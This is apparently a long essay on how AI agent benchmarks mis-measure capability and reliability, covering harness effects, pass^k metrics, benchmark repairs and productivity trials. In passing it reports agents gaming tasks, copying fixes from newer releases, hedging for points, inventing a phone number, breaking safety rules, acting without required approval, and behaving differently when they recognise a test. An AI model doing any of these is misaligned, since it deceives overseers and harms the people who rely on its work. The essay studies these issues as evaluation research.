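The harness sometimes makes a large difference to the score. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its rules. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. The effort settings also differed, but the lower-scoring run used the higher setting and cost more ($26,000 compared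 with $19,000).

The choice of harness matters less on more ordinary work. ShellBench's five harnesses averaged between 42.9% and 45.2%. In Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, but Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as which good harness was used. So a published score may be a fair guide to how the same model will do in another harness, or may be off by 37 points, and users can't be sure which without testing the model in that harness.

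### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers have responded by using other kinds of evaluation instead of benchmarks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for giving an agent one or a few long, messy tasks and studying closely what happens. It describes five features of these evaluations: the setting is real, the tasks are long and complex, there are few tasks, people may help, and the result is based on reading logs instead of an average score. An evaluation needn't have all five.

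Kapoor (who also worked on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard) and the other researchers argue that benchmarks can either overstate or understate what agents can do. They can overstate it because any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Harbor, for example, is a platform for both running benchmarks and training. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real settings. They can understate capability when an agent fails because of a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) or a rate limit that a person could clear in seconds. They can also understate it by giving agents too small a budget. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, and spending that much on each of 500 tasks would be prohibitively expensive.

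An agent with a generous budget and occasional help may complete more real work than its score on a faultless benchmark would suggest, so S\* − R in the earlier notation can be negative.

In its first experiment, under the name CRUX, the group had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The programming was easy. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent could handle the rest: signing the app, putting a privacy policy online, filling out Apple's forms and responding to reviewers. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness and gave it its own Mac, email address and developer account.

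*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the longer essay by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, reports that the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

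The agent made two notable errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, so one of them had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, and the researchers noticed only later. The published app has a sound switch that doesn't work, and one of its App Store screenshots has formatting errors.

People did more than make that single intervention. They spent about eight hours setting up the agent and ran two rehearsals. They also created the developer account and approved the final release, as Apple's rules require. A spammer would need to do most of the setup only once, so the team warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

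The experiment shows that an agent can get an app into the store, but it provides little evidence of how often one would succeed. An agent that succeeds in only one attempt out of ten could still succeed in the only attempt it makes. Single cases also can't rank models, since luck may affect the results more than the difference between the models does. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates per dollar or over many attempts where that is affordable.

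Human help makes the results harder to interpret. In one project, two agents tried to train a model to act as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both failed and gamed the task. Claude Code succeeded with human guidance, but it isn't obvious how much of that success was due to the agent.

What the experimenters say they are measuring also matters. People who disagreed about the C compiler were often judging different things. It was impressive as a demonstration that agents can work for a long time on a well-defined project, but less impressive as software. Users complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", a standard first program, without extra setup.

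### When the agent recognizes a test

Models increasingly recognize evaluations and sometimes behave differently in them. Kapoor and colleagues think trying to hide the test is futile, partly because future agents may find descriptions of CRUX online. They told the agent about the evaluation and which kinds of help it could ask for. They think recognition matters most when researchers are testing whether a model behaves well. An agent that completes a difficult task has shown that it can do it, even if it knew it was being tested.

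Companies care about what an agent will do in everyday work as well as what it can do. Even on a benchmark with no faults, an agent that checks its work more carefully during tests would earn a score that overstates its everyday performance, while one that holds back during tests would score too low. It remains unclear how much either effect changes scores on a benchmark like SWE-bench.

### Newer benchmarks with lower scores

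Several recent benchmarks look much more like paid work, and agents do worse on most of them than on SWE-bench Verified. Two of them, Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (2026) and Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, come from companies that supply AI developers with expert-made data. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports the latest results for the Agents' Last Exam benchmark and for MBABench.

| Benchmark | Work | Best pass rate | Model |
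|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 68.6% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| ShellBench | Everyday requests in messy workspaces | 62.5% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Professional projects in 55 fields | 45.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% | GPT-6 Astra |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Tax returns and advice from client files | 10.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

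When Agents' Last Exam came out in June 2026, its best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of tasks. The same agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. The lower score doesn't mean the older benchmark's score is inflated, because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. An agent can be good at short command-line tasks like Terminal-Bench's and bad at long specialist projects, such as laying out a circuit board or analyzing a brain scan.

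Sun and colleagues sorted the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They attribute these failures mainly to missing professional knowledge. Agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the software a specialist would use. Terminal-Bench mostly doesn't test professional knowledge.

Faults in a benchmark can also lower scores. According to an archived results page, GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the 147 public tasks in the first version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. On version 1.1, which has 122 public tasks, they passed 42.6% and 43.4%. The earlier scores were too low if the revision removed broken tasks, but if it removed tasks that were merely hard, the benchmark became easier. Either way, some of the apparent progress since June comes from the revision.

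Scores also depend on how strict the pass mark is. Gemini 4 Carbon fully completes 45.9% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but its average score with partial credit is 77.4%. DAYJOB: Tax requires an agent to meet 95% of the grading criteria to pass. That may be reasonable for a tax return, where one mistake can be expensive, but an agent with a 10.8% pass rate doesn't necessarily get nine tenths of the work wrong.

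Low scores can rise quickly. The best score on APEX-Agents was 24.0% in January 2026 and 68.6% by September, though the later score was on a revised version of the benchmark. Companies that sell training data also have some financial interest in benchmarks on which models still do badly.

Poor performance on the kind of real work an older benchmark claims to measure would be stronger evidence against it. METR's maintainers provided some of this evidence when they rejected patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. A low score on tax returns is not this kind of evidence against a coding benchmark.

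### Realism requires more verification

More realistic benchmarks are also harder to protect. Shao and colleagues describe five stages of realism, each giving the agent more information or control that it can misuse. A benchmark may combine several stages.

| Stage | What it adds | How an agent can misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | A repeatable test | Recall or look up the answers |
| Scripted interaction | Simulated users and model judges | Steer the simulator or the judge |
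| Sandbox | Tools and feedback | Work out the rule that generates the tasks |
| Container | Whole code repositories and system files | Reach hidden answers or alter the grader |
| Live or adaptive test | Changing tasks and repeated feedback | Use the feedback to find the answer |

They therefore distinguish scoring, which gives the agent credit, from verification, which provides evidence that it earned the credit in the intended way. For fixed questions, checking where they came from may be enough. A container also needs isolation and checks on the submitted files, and builders should repeat the audit whenever the tasks, agents or harness change. HackDetect, the team's method for auditing logs, is one such check.

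Senior SWE-bench sets programming tasks at the level of an experienced engineer. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that agents repeatedly copied fixes from newer releases of the software they were supposed to repair, and that the benchmark's maintainers removed five tasks from the score. On APEX-Agents, models gained points by hedging their answers, so Mercor (2026) changed the grading to stop rewarding this. ShellBench checks safety as well as correctness. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that 26,151 of 53,100 runs were correct, but 2,589 of those broke a safety rule. Grading correctness alone would have given an average of 49.2%, compared with 44.4% when runs also had to be safe.

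Benchmark builders sometimes have to give up some realism to verify results. Agents' Last Exam hides its reference answers from the agent and grades mostly with scripts, but it can do this only because it rejected tasks like designing a new game. Cutting off internet access would stop agents from copying a bug fix from a newer release, but an engineer at work who found that release would usually just install it.

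Making a benchmark more realistic can thus shrink S\* − R, the gap that would remain even if the benchmark had no faults, but it can also create new ways for S − S\* to grow. A benchmark that tests exactly the right work may still produce a less accurate score than a simpler one if nobody checks how agents earned their points.

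## Why an average success rate hides unreliability

A benchmark score usually comes from a single run of each task. It shows what share of the tasks the agent completed, but not whether the agent would complete the same tasks again, which anyone who gives an agent recurring work needs to know.

### Three ways to count success

Suppose an agent succeeds at a certain task with probability p, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. Then for that task

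pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The benchmark score for each metric is its average over all tasks.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains how to estimate these figures from recorded runs. Suppose an agent passes three of five runs of a task. The five runs form ten pairs. Both runs pass in three pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. At least one run passes in nine pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the 60% pass rate would give 36% for pass^2, which is too high because squaring also pairs each run with itself.

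### Two agents that both score 60%

A steady agent that always passes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has the same expected success rate as an erratic agent that has a 60% chance of passing each task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |
| Tasks with the same result in two runs | 100% | 52% |

A user can plan around the steady agent by learning which tasks it fails, giving those to someone else, and letting the agent do the rest unsupervised. The erratic agent has no tasks that are safe to leave unsupervised. If it prepares the same report every week, it will get the report wrong about two weeks in five, and nobody can predict which weeks.

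With one run per task, both agents pass roughly 60 of 100 tasks, and the results don't show whether the 40 failed tasks would fail again. In a second run, the steady agent repeats every result, while the erratic one repeats only about half.

These two agents are the extremes. If an agent's true average is m, its pass^k lies between m^k and m. An agent that averages 60% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 1.7% to 60%.

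Real agents can differ almost this much. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 tasks involving shops, travel bookings, car insurance and internal company support. A language model played the person asking for help, and the grader mainly checked the final state of the database. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
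|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 222 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average success rate, but Astra is much more consistent. It passed 46% of the tasks every time, compared with 13% for Kimi. Most of the tasks Astra always failed were possible, since Kimi passed at least 116 of those 147.

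Some of the variation in these results comes from the testing rather than the agents. The simulated user phrased things differently from one attempt to the next, and the team counted technical errors, such as failed connections to the model, as failures.

An average can also hide why a model got better. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, before and after extra training for this kind of work. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in the five fields, but its pass@5 didn't change significantly and its pass@20 barely changed. The training seems to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

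### Four dimensions of reliability

People mean more by reliability than repeating the same outcome. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which first appeared in February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries assess their systems. They identified four dimensions of reliability and defined twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the team computes it |
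|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaving the same way when run again | Agreement between five runs in outcomes, actions and resources used |
| Robustness | Coping with changed conditions | Success rate with faulty tools, reformatted data or reworded instructions, divided by the normal success rate and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Knowing when it is likely to fail | 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 or 0) |
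| Safety | Limiting the harm from failures | 1 minus the chance of breaking a rule times the average severity |

A task's consistency score for outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that passed. It is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. The steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.04, though the erratic agent's score would average about 0.23 if p came from only five runs.

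An earlier version of this formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the team maintains. The team corrected the formula after several readers noticed the error.

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it will pass than on those it will fail. The steady agent could report 60% confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated, but those reports wouldn't help a user tell which tasks it can do.

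The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The team keeps safety separate because an average can hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average. An agent that does serious harm in one task out of 100 gets 0.99, the same score as an agent that commits a minor violation in four.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 validation tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 airline tasks with known errors. Where possible, they set the models' randomness to zero. Results still varied between runs, because small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic can lead an agent to take different steps.

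Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, but outcome consistency remained low. Agents coped well when a tool failed, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

Part of this lag comes from how reliability is measured. In Princeton University's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness, a third of the reliability score, was never below 0.84, so it had little room to rise. Agents can also score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. An agent that went from failing every task to passing every task would show no improvement on this metric. The four most accurate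 agents did have high outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87. The results therefore support the claim that reliability rose slowly, but the size of the lag depends on which metrics are used.

None of these models came out in the second half of 2026. The results from Li and colleagues include some that did, and those models show a different pattern. GPT-6 Astra passed far more tasks on every attempt than GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its average success rate was lower. Claude Opus 5 had about twice the average success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 and passed more than three times as many tasks on all 20 attempts. On this benchmark, consistency has recently grown faster than accuracy. This is only one benchmark and one of the four dimensions, so it is too early to say the lag has ended.

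The newest agents are still far from consistent. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tests agents on 100 simulated workdays in which language models play the agent's colleagues. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, succeeded 68.2% of the time on a single run. Over three runs, it passed 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times. The model that graded the runs probably added little of this variation, because it gave the same verdict on 98.1% of runs when it graded them repeatedly. But the benchmark includes only tasks that at least one of four models failed at least once during development, which makes agents look less reliable than they would on a random sample of office work.

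Other benchmarks show similar instability. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues ran five agents five times each on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks changed category (pass, partial or fail) between runs. They also cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent's score varied by up to 6 points from run to run. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tasks that go beyond fixing reported issues, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

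### What a failure costs

One CoworkerBench task puts the agent in charge of programming at a TV station. A network broadcast has displaced a local show, and the agent has to rearrange the schedule and tell everyone affected. It must not offer the show's advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything right in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a slot without approval, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser already had the email.

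Pass@3 counts a task as solved if at least one of three runs passes. Astra passed 32 tasks on some runs but not others, and in half of those tasks a failing run did something the task forbade.

How much an agent's success rate is worth depends on what its failures cost. If a success is worth V and a failure costs L, handing over a task has an average value of

pV − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(V + L). As an invented example, suppose each success saves $10. If a failure costs $10, the erratic agent gains $2 per task on average. If a failure costs $190, it loses $70 per task, and an agent would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to be worth using. The steady agent gains $6 per task in both cases, provided that the user gives it only the tasks it can do and leaves the others to someone else.

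Rare but damaging failures are also hard to find. An agent that does serious damage in 1% of runs has about a 95% chance of doing none in five test runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests more runs where results vary or mistakes matter more. It also recommends setting a minimum for each metric before testing and not combining the metrics into one score.

### Checking, retrying and choosing the best attempt

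Pass^k can understate how useful an agent is, because many users don't need it to succeed every time. A programmer who reads and tests each suggestion from a coding assistant can throw away the bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues think human review allowed coding assistants to spread despite their imperfect reliability. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but shouldn't work alone.

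If results are easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo, the erratic agent is the better choice. With eight attempts, it will almost certainly produce a good result, while the steady agent will never complete more than 60% of the tasks. For the same reason, a user who can recognize good work might prefer Kimi K3, which passed 94% of its tasks at least once, to GPT-6 Astra, which passed 71%.

The difficulty is recognizing good work. Li and colleagues found that 81% of failed runs ended normally after the agent had used a tool that changes records, so they looked finished. Suppose a user retries the erratic agent until a run looks finished, every successful run does, and 81% of the failed ones do too. The share of accepted runs that are correct is then

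0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.81) ≈ 65%

which is only five points better than accepting the first attempt. The user may also have to undo whatever the rejected runs changed.

Having another model choose among the attempts doesn't necessarily help. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether the agent had handled its workday well, without showing them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. The models read the two failed TV station runs 30 times in total and approved them every time. *Inference Scaling fLaws*, a paper from the agent evaluation group at Princeton University, analyzes how a checker's mistakes limit the benefit of repeated attempts.

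Retrying doesn't help with constant failures like the steady agent's. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage analysis. In one of its categories, 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of their three attempts at every task, and the same failures kept recurring.

An agent with near-perfect accuracy must also be consistent, so unreliability might disappear as agents improve. If Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on the repaired SWE-bench Pro is its true average, its pass^8 must be at least 95%. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for near-perfect agents, but point out that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would not be very useful.

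### A repair to the reporting

Benchmark builders can address much of this without writing new tasks or changing graders. They can run every task several times and publish pass^k next to the average, along with how many tasks the agent always or never passes. The main obstacle is cost, since five runs cost about five times as much as one.

Unlike the repairable faults, unreliability doesn't make the average score wrong. The score correctly reports how often the agent succeeded. R, the share of comparable real tasks that an agent completes acceptably, is also an average. The erratic agent could score 60% on a benchmark and complete 60% of a company's tasks, so that S − R is zero, and the company still couldn't leave it unsupervised. The mistake is to treat the average as evidence of dependability, which it wasn't designed to measure. This mildly supports the measurement explanation, but only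 mildly, because the same tasks can supply most of the missing information.

Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether faulty tasks caused the unreliability, by comparing results on all of τ-bench's airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for every agent, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The comparison is rough with only 26 tasks, but if faulty tasks had caused most of the inconsistency, removing them should have reduced it.

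Running a task 100 times gives a precise estimate of how reliably an agent does that task under the benchmark's conditions. But Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra runs can't make up for a selection of tasks that doesn't represent the work. An agent that handles one polite, cooperative customer 100 times in a row may still fail with the next customer.

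## Tests that could tell the two explanations apart

Separating the two explanations for an agent's gap requires three numbers: its reported score (S), its score after the benchmark's faults are repaired (S\*), and its success rate on comparable real tasks (R). S − S\* is the effect of the faults, and S\* − R is the gap that would remain without them.

As an invented example, suppose an agent scores 70% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The maintainers repair the benchmark, run the agent again and get 64%. A company then gives the agent 100 tasks of the kind the benchmark claims to represent, and accepts 45 of the results. The gap is

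70 − 45 = (70 − 64) + (64 − 45) = 6 + 19

Faults account for 6 of the 25 points, so here the measurement explanation would be mostly right. But if the tasks are random samples, the 95% margin of error on the remaining 19 points is about plus or minus 11, mostly because the company tried only 100 real tasks. With 25 real tasks, the margin would be about 20 points, and the remaining gap could be zero. Fixing every fault therefore can't settle the question unless somebody also collects results from enough real tasks.

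### Repair a benchmark and score the same agents again

If agents do better on benchmarks than at work because the benchmarks have faults, fixing those faults should lower the agents' scores to about their success rates in real work. Any gap that remains supports the measurement explanation.

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) repaired a set of 690 simulated office tasks from 2024. Some instructions said "more than" when the answer key was based on "less than". In another task, agents lost credit for refusing to schedule a meeting past 6 p.m., although the instructions forbade such meetings. The corrections raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%. Its published score in 2024 was 43%, so comparing that figure with the new one would make the repairs appear to add 14 points instead of eight. The other six probably come from a newer harness.

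Claude Fable 5 completes 97.7% of the repaired tasks. If the bug explanation is right, the model should also complete nearly all comparable requests in a real office. Styles and Miller don't test this, but they consider the score optimistic because a real inbox contains thousands of old messages and spam. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so models may have memorized some of them.

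*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced loose text matching. On one baseline agent, this reduced false negatives (successes that the grader rejects) by about 11%. How much that raises a score depends on how many false negatives there were. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) give scores for a 165-task subset in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They tested GPT-5.5 under four sets of conditions, reviewed the runs graded as failures by hand, and found 9 to 14 successes among them in each set.

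Errors can also come from the software around the grader. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses, one general-purpose and one written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, scores were 13 points lower in the general-purpose harness. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to how conversations end. τ-bench grades a conversation only after a formal ending, such as a stop signal from the simulated customer. The general-purpose harness often sent a last message and quit without one, so τ-bench graded only 51% of its runs and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures.

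When Liu graded the missing runs from saved records, the two harnesses tied. Most of the new passes were on tasks that only require looking up information, which agents pass as long as they leave the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the general-purpose harness's pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found an error that raised scores instead. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state by resetting the database and running the reference solution in it, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterward. Chen's harness then checked the database again, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself, and almost every run passed. When Chen replayed the 4,320 runs on a clean database, success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent came first. τ-bench's own software records the agent's result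 before the reset, so this error doesn't show that published τ-bench scores are too high.

The table also includes two smaller changes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* reports one for ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific data analysis. The other comes from the stronger SWE-bench tests by Yu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Agent | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | GPT-4 | 49% | 57% | Styles and Miller |
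| WebArena-Lite | GPT-5.5, best of four settings | 30.9% | 38.2% | Gan and colleagues |
| τ-bench, 41 airline tasks | General-purpose harness, nine models | 30% | 43% | Liu |
| τ-bench | All agents in Chen's harness | 94.3% | 65.5% | Chen |
| ScienceAgentBench | Qwen3-8B | 6.5% | 8.2% | *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* |
| SWE-bench Verified | Amazon's agent, the former leader | 55.0% | 53.6% | Yu and colleagues |

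Four of the six scores rose, as most did after the Terminal-Bench repairs. This counts against the view that faults explain why agents look better on benchmarks than at work, but it doesn't refute it, because the results depend on which runs the auditors reviewed. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, so they could only raise scores, while the TestJack audit reviewed only passing runs and could only lower them. A fair test would review a random sample of both failed and passing runs.

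Regrading saved runs keeps the agent's behavior fixed, so any change in score must come from the grading. But it can't show what the agent would have done with clearer instructions, and it can go wrong while still producing a score. When Liu regraded four sets of telecom runs from τ²-bench, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points because the software misidentified the type of run and left out the simulated customer's tools.

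Some benchmark repairs also leave no usable comparison of scores before and after. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 fixes and gives new scores for many agents, but doesn't list the same agents' old scores alongside them.

### Compare public and hidden results

If developers have tuned their agents to public tasks, or models have memorized the answers, scores should fall on hidden tasks of the same kind. If the bug explanation is right, the hidden scores should then match performance in real work. If the measurement explanation is right, a gap between scores and real performance should remain even if public and hidden scores agree, because both sets of tasks leave out the same parts of the work.

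In a 2025 competition, public scores seem not to have predicted hidden scores at all. Teams built agents for AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that 149 teams registered. In the execution track, where teams improved the code that carries out a plan, public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of −0.13. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public scores "carry no signal about hidden performance".

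That claim is too strong, because the correlation covers only 13 teams. With so few teams, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.5 could plausibly produce this result.

Overfitting would normally lower the hidden scores, but the average fell by only 1.4 points. The hidden tasks involved new types of equipment, though, and may have been easier or harder than the public ones. In the planning track, where teams improved the instructions for making plans, the average fell by 11.3 points, yet the rank correlation was 0.69. Public rankings therefore predicted hidden rankings better in the track with the stronger sign of overfitting.

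Noise is a more likely cause. Each score came from 11 tasks, so one task was worth about 9 points. If an agent can pass about half of all such tasks, its score on a random 11 has a standard error of about 15 points. Chance could easily produce the changes seen here, where the public leader fell from eight passes to five and two other teams rose from five to seven.

The teams probably also had similar abilities. They all had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B, and the same four specialist agents, and they could edit only part of the code. The 13 teams had just five different public scores between them.

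The competition did contain one clear bug. A component meant to make up 10% of the final score ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it contributed almost nothing to the total. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams.

### How noise hides a real relationship

In statistics, the reliability of a score is the share of the variation between agents that reflects real differences rather than chance. Noise weakens correlations according to

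observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If the two reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, even a perfect relationship shows up as

√(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75

An observed correlation of 0.6 between a benchmark and a field outcome would then point to a true correlation of about 0.8. Anyone who concludes from the 0.6 that the benchmark misses much of what matters may be mistaking noise for a flaw in the benchmark.

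Reliability also depends on how much the agents being compared differ in ability. Suppose chance gives each score a standard deviation of 15 points. If the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is 20² / (20² + 15²) = 0.64. If their standard deviation is 5 points, the reliability is only 0.1. Two tests of exactly the same ability would then have an expected correlation of 0.1, and with 13 teams, the observed correlation could easily be −0.13 by chance. The formula is for ordinary correlations, but noise weakens rank correlations in much the same way.

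Noise and a narrow range of ability are therefore enough to account for the execution result, so that result supports neither explanation. Correcting the figure wouldn't help, because dividing −0.13 by 0.1 gives −1.3, and a correlation can't be below −1. The correction is useful only when both scores are fairly reliable.

A more informative study would use hundreds of hidden tasks, several runs of each, and agents ranging from weak to strong. It would also include a second hidden set with a different kind of task, such as vague requests from the same projects. If scores hold up on the first set but drop on the second, neither memorized answers nor tuning to particular tasks can explain the drop.

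### Change one feature at a time

Benchmarks differ from real work in many ways, so measuring the gap between S\* and R isn't enough to identify its cause. Researchers can test one difference at a time by making a single feature of a benchmark more realistic and keeping the rest fixed. If the measurement explanation is right, scores should move toward R, and the size of each change in score shows how much that feature matters. If the bug explanation is right, scores on a sound benchmark should change little.

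The grader is the easiest feature to change, because the agents don't have to run again. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grading model from a different family gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents identically. A shift that large could create or hide a gap on its own, so S\* and R need the same standard of success. For this reason, METR had the maintainers in its study review human patches too.

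A different grader can also change rankings. Liu regraded 800 saved airline runs from τ²-bench under revised criteria. The result changed for 77 of them, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

Researchers could test the effect of the instructions by giving agents the original bug report in one run and a full list of requirements in another. A lower score with the bug report would seem to support the measurement explanation. But the tests might be faulty and demand details that nobody could infer from the report, so the grader has to accept every reasonable reading. XYEval's misleading suggestions largely avoid this problem because they don't change the underlying task.

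Replacing the simulated user can change how agents behave without changing their average success rate. When Chen had the simulated customer write in Chinese, overall success did not clearly change, but the rate at which one agent's runs broke down changed by a factor of two to ten. Seshadri and colleagues' experiment with human customers is closer to a test that could tell the two explanations apart.

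More runs per task make an average more precise but shouldn't move it in either direction.

These experiments should come after the repairs, since a faulty grader can produce a false effect. Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a limit of 15 steps and then 25. Under the original grader, its successes fell from 49 to 43 with the higher limit. After human review, they fell only from 58 to 57.

### Check scores against field outcomes

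METR's maintainer study is the closest existing comparison between benchmark scores and an outside judgment of the same work. Productivity trials use a broader criterion, the time developers save.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterward believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

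METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

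METR considers these data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the estimates, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the newer models probably speed developers up materially. Its options for new studies include shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it.

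Even a flawless trial of this kind wouldn't measure R, because it compares developers with and without AI, while a benchmark tests an agent alone. An agent that resolves half the issues could still slow down an expert who has to check every attempt. The slowdown in 2025 therefore shows that a benchmark score is a poor guide to time saved, but not that S\* − R was large. The apparent change since then is consistent with rising scores, but the tools, developers and projects also changed.

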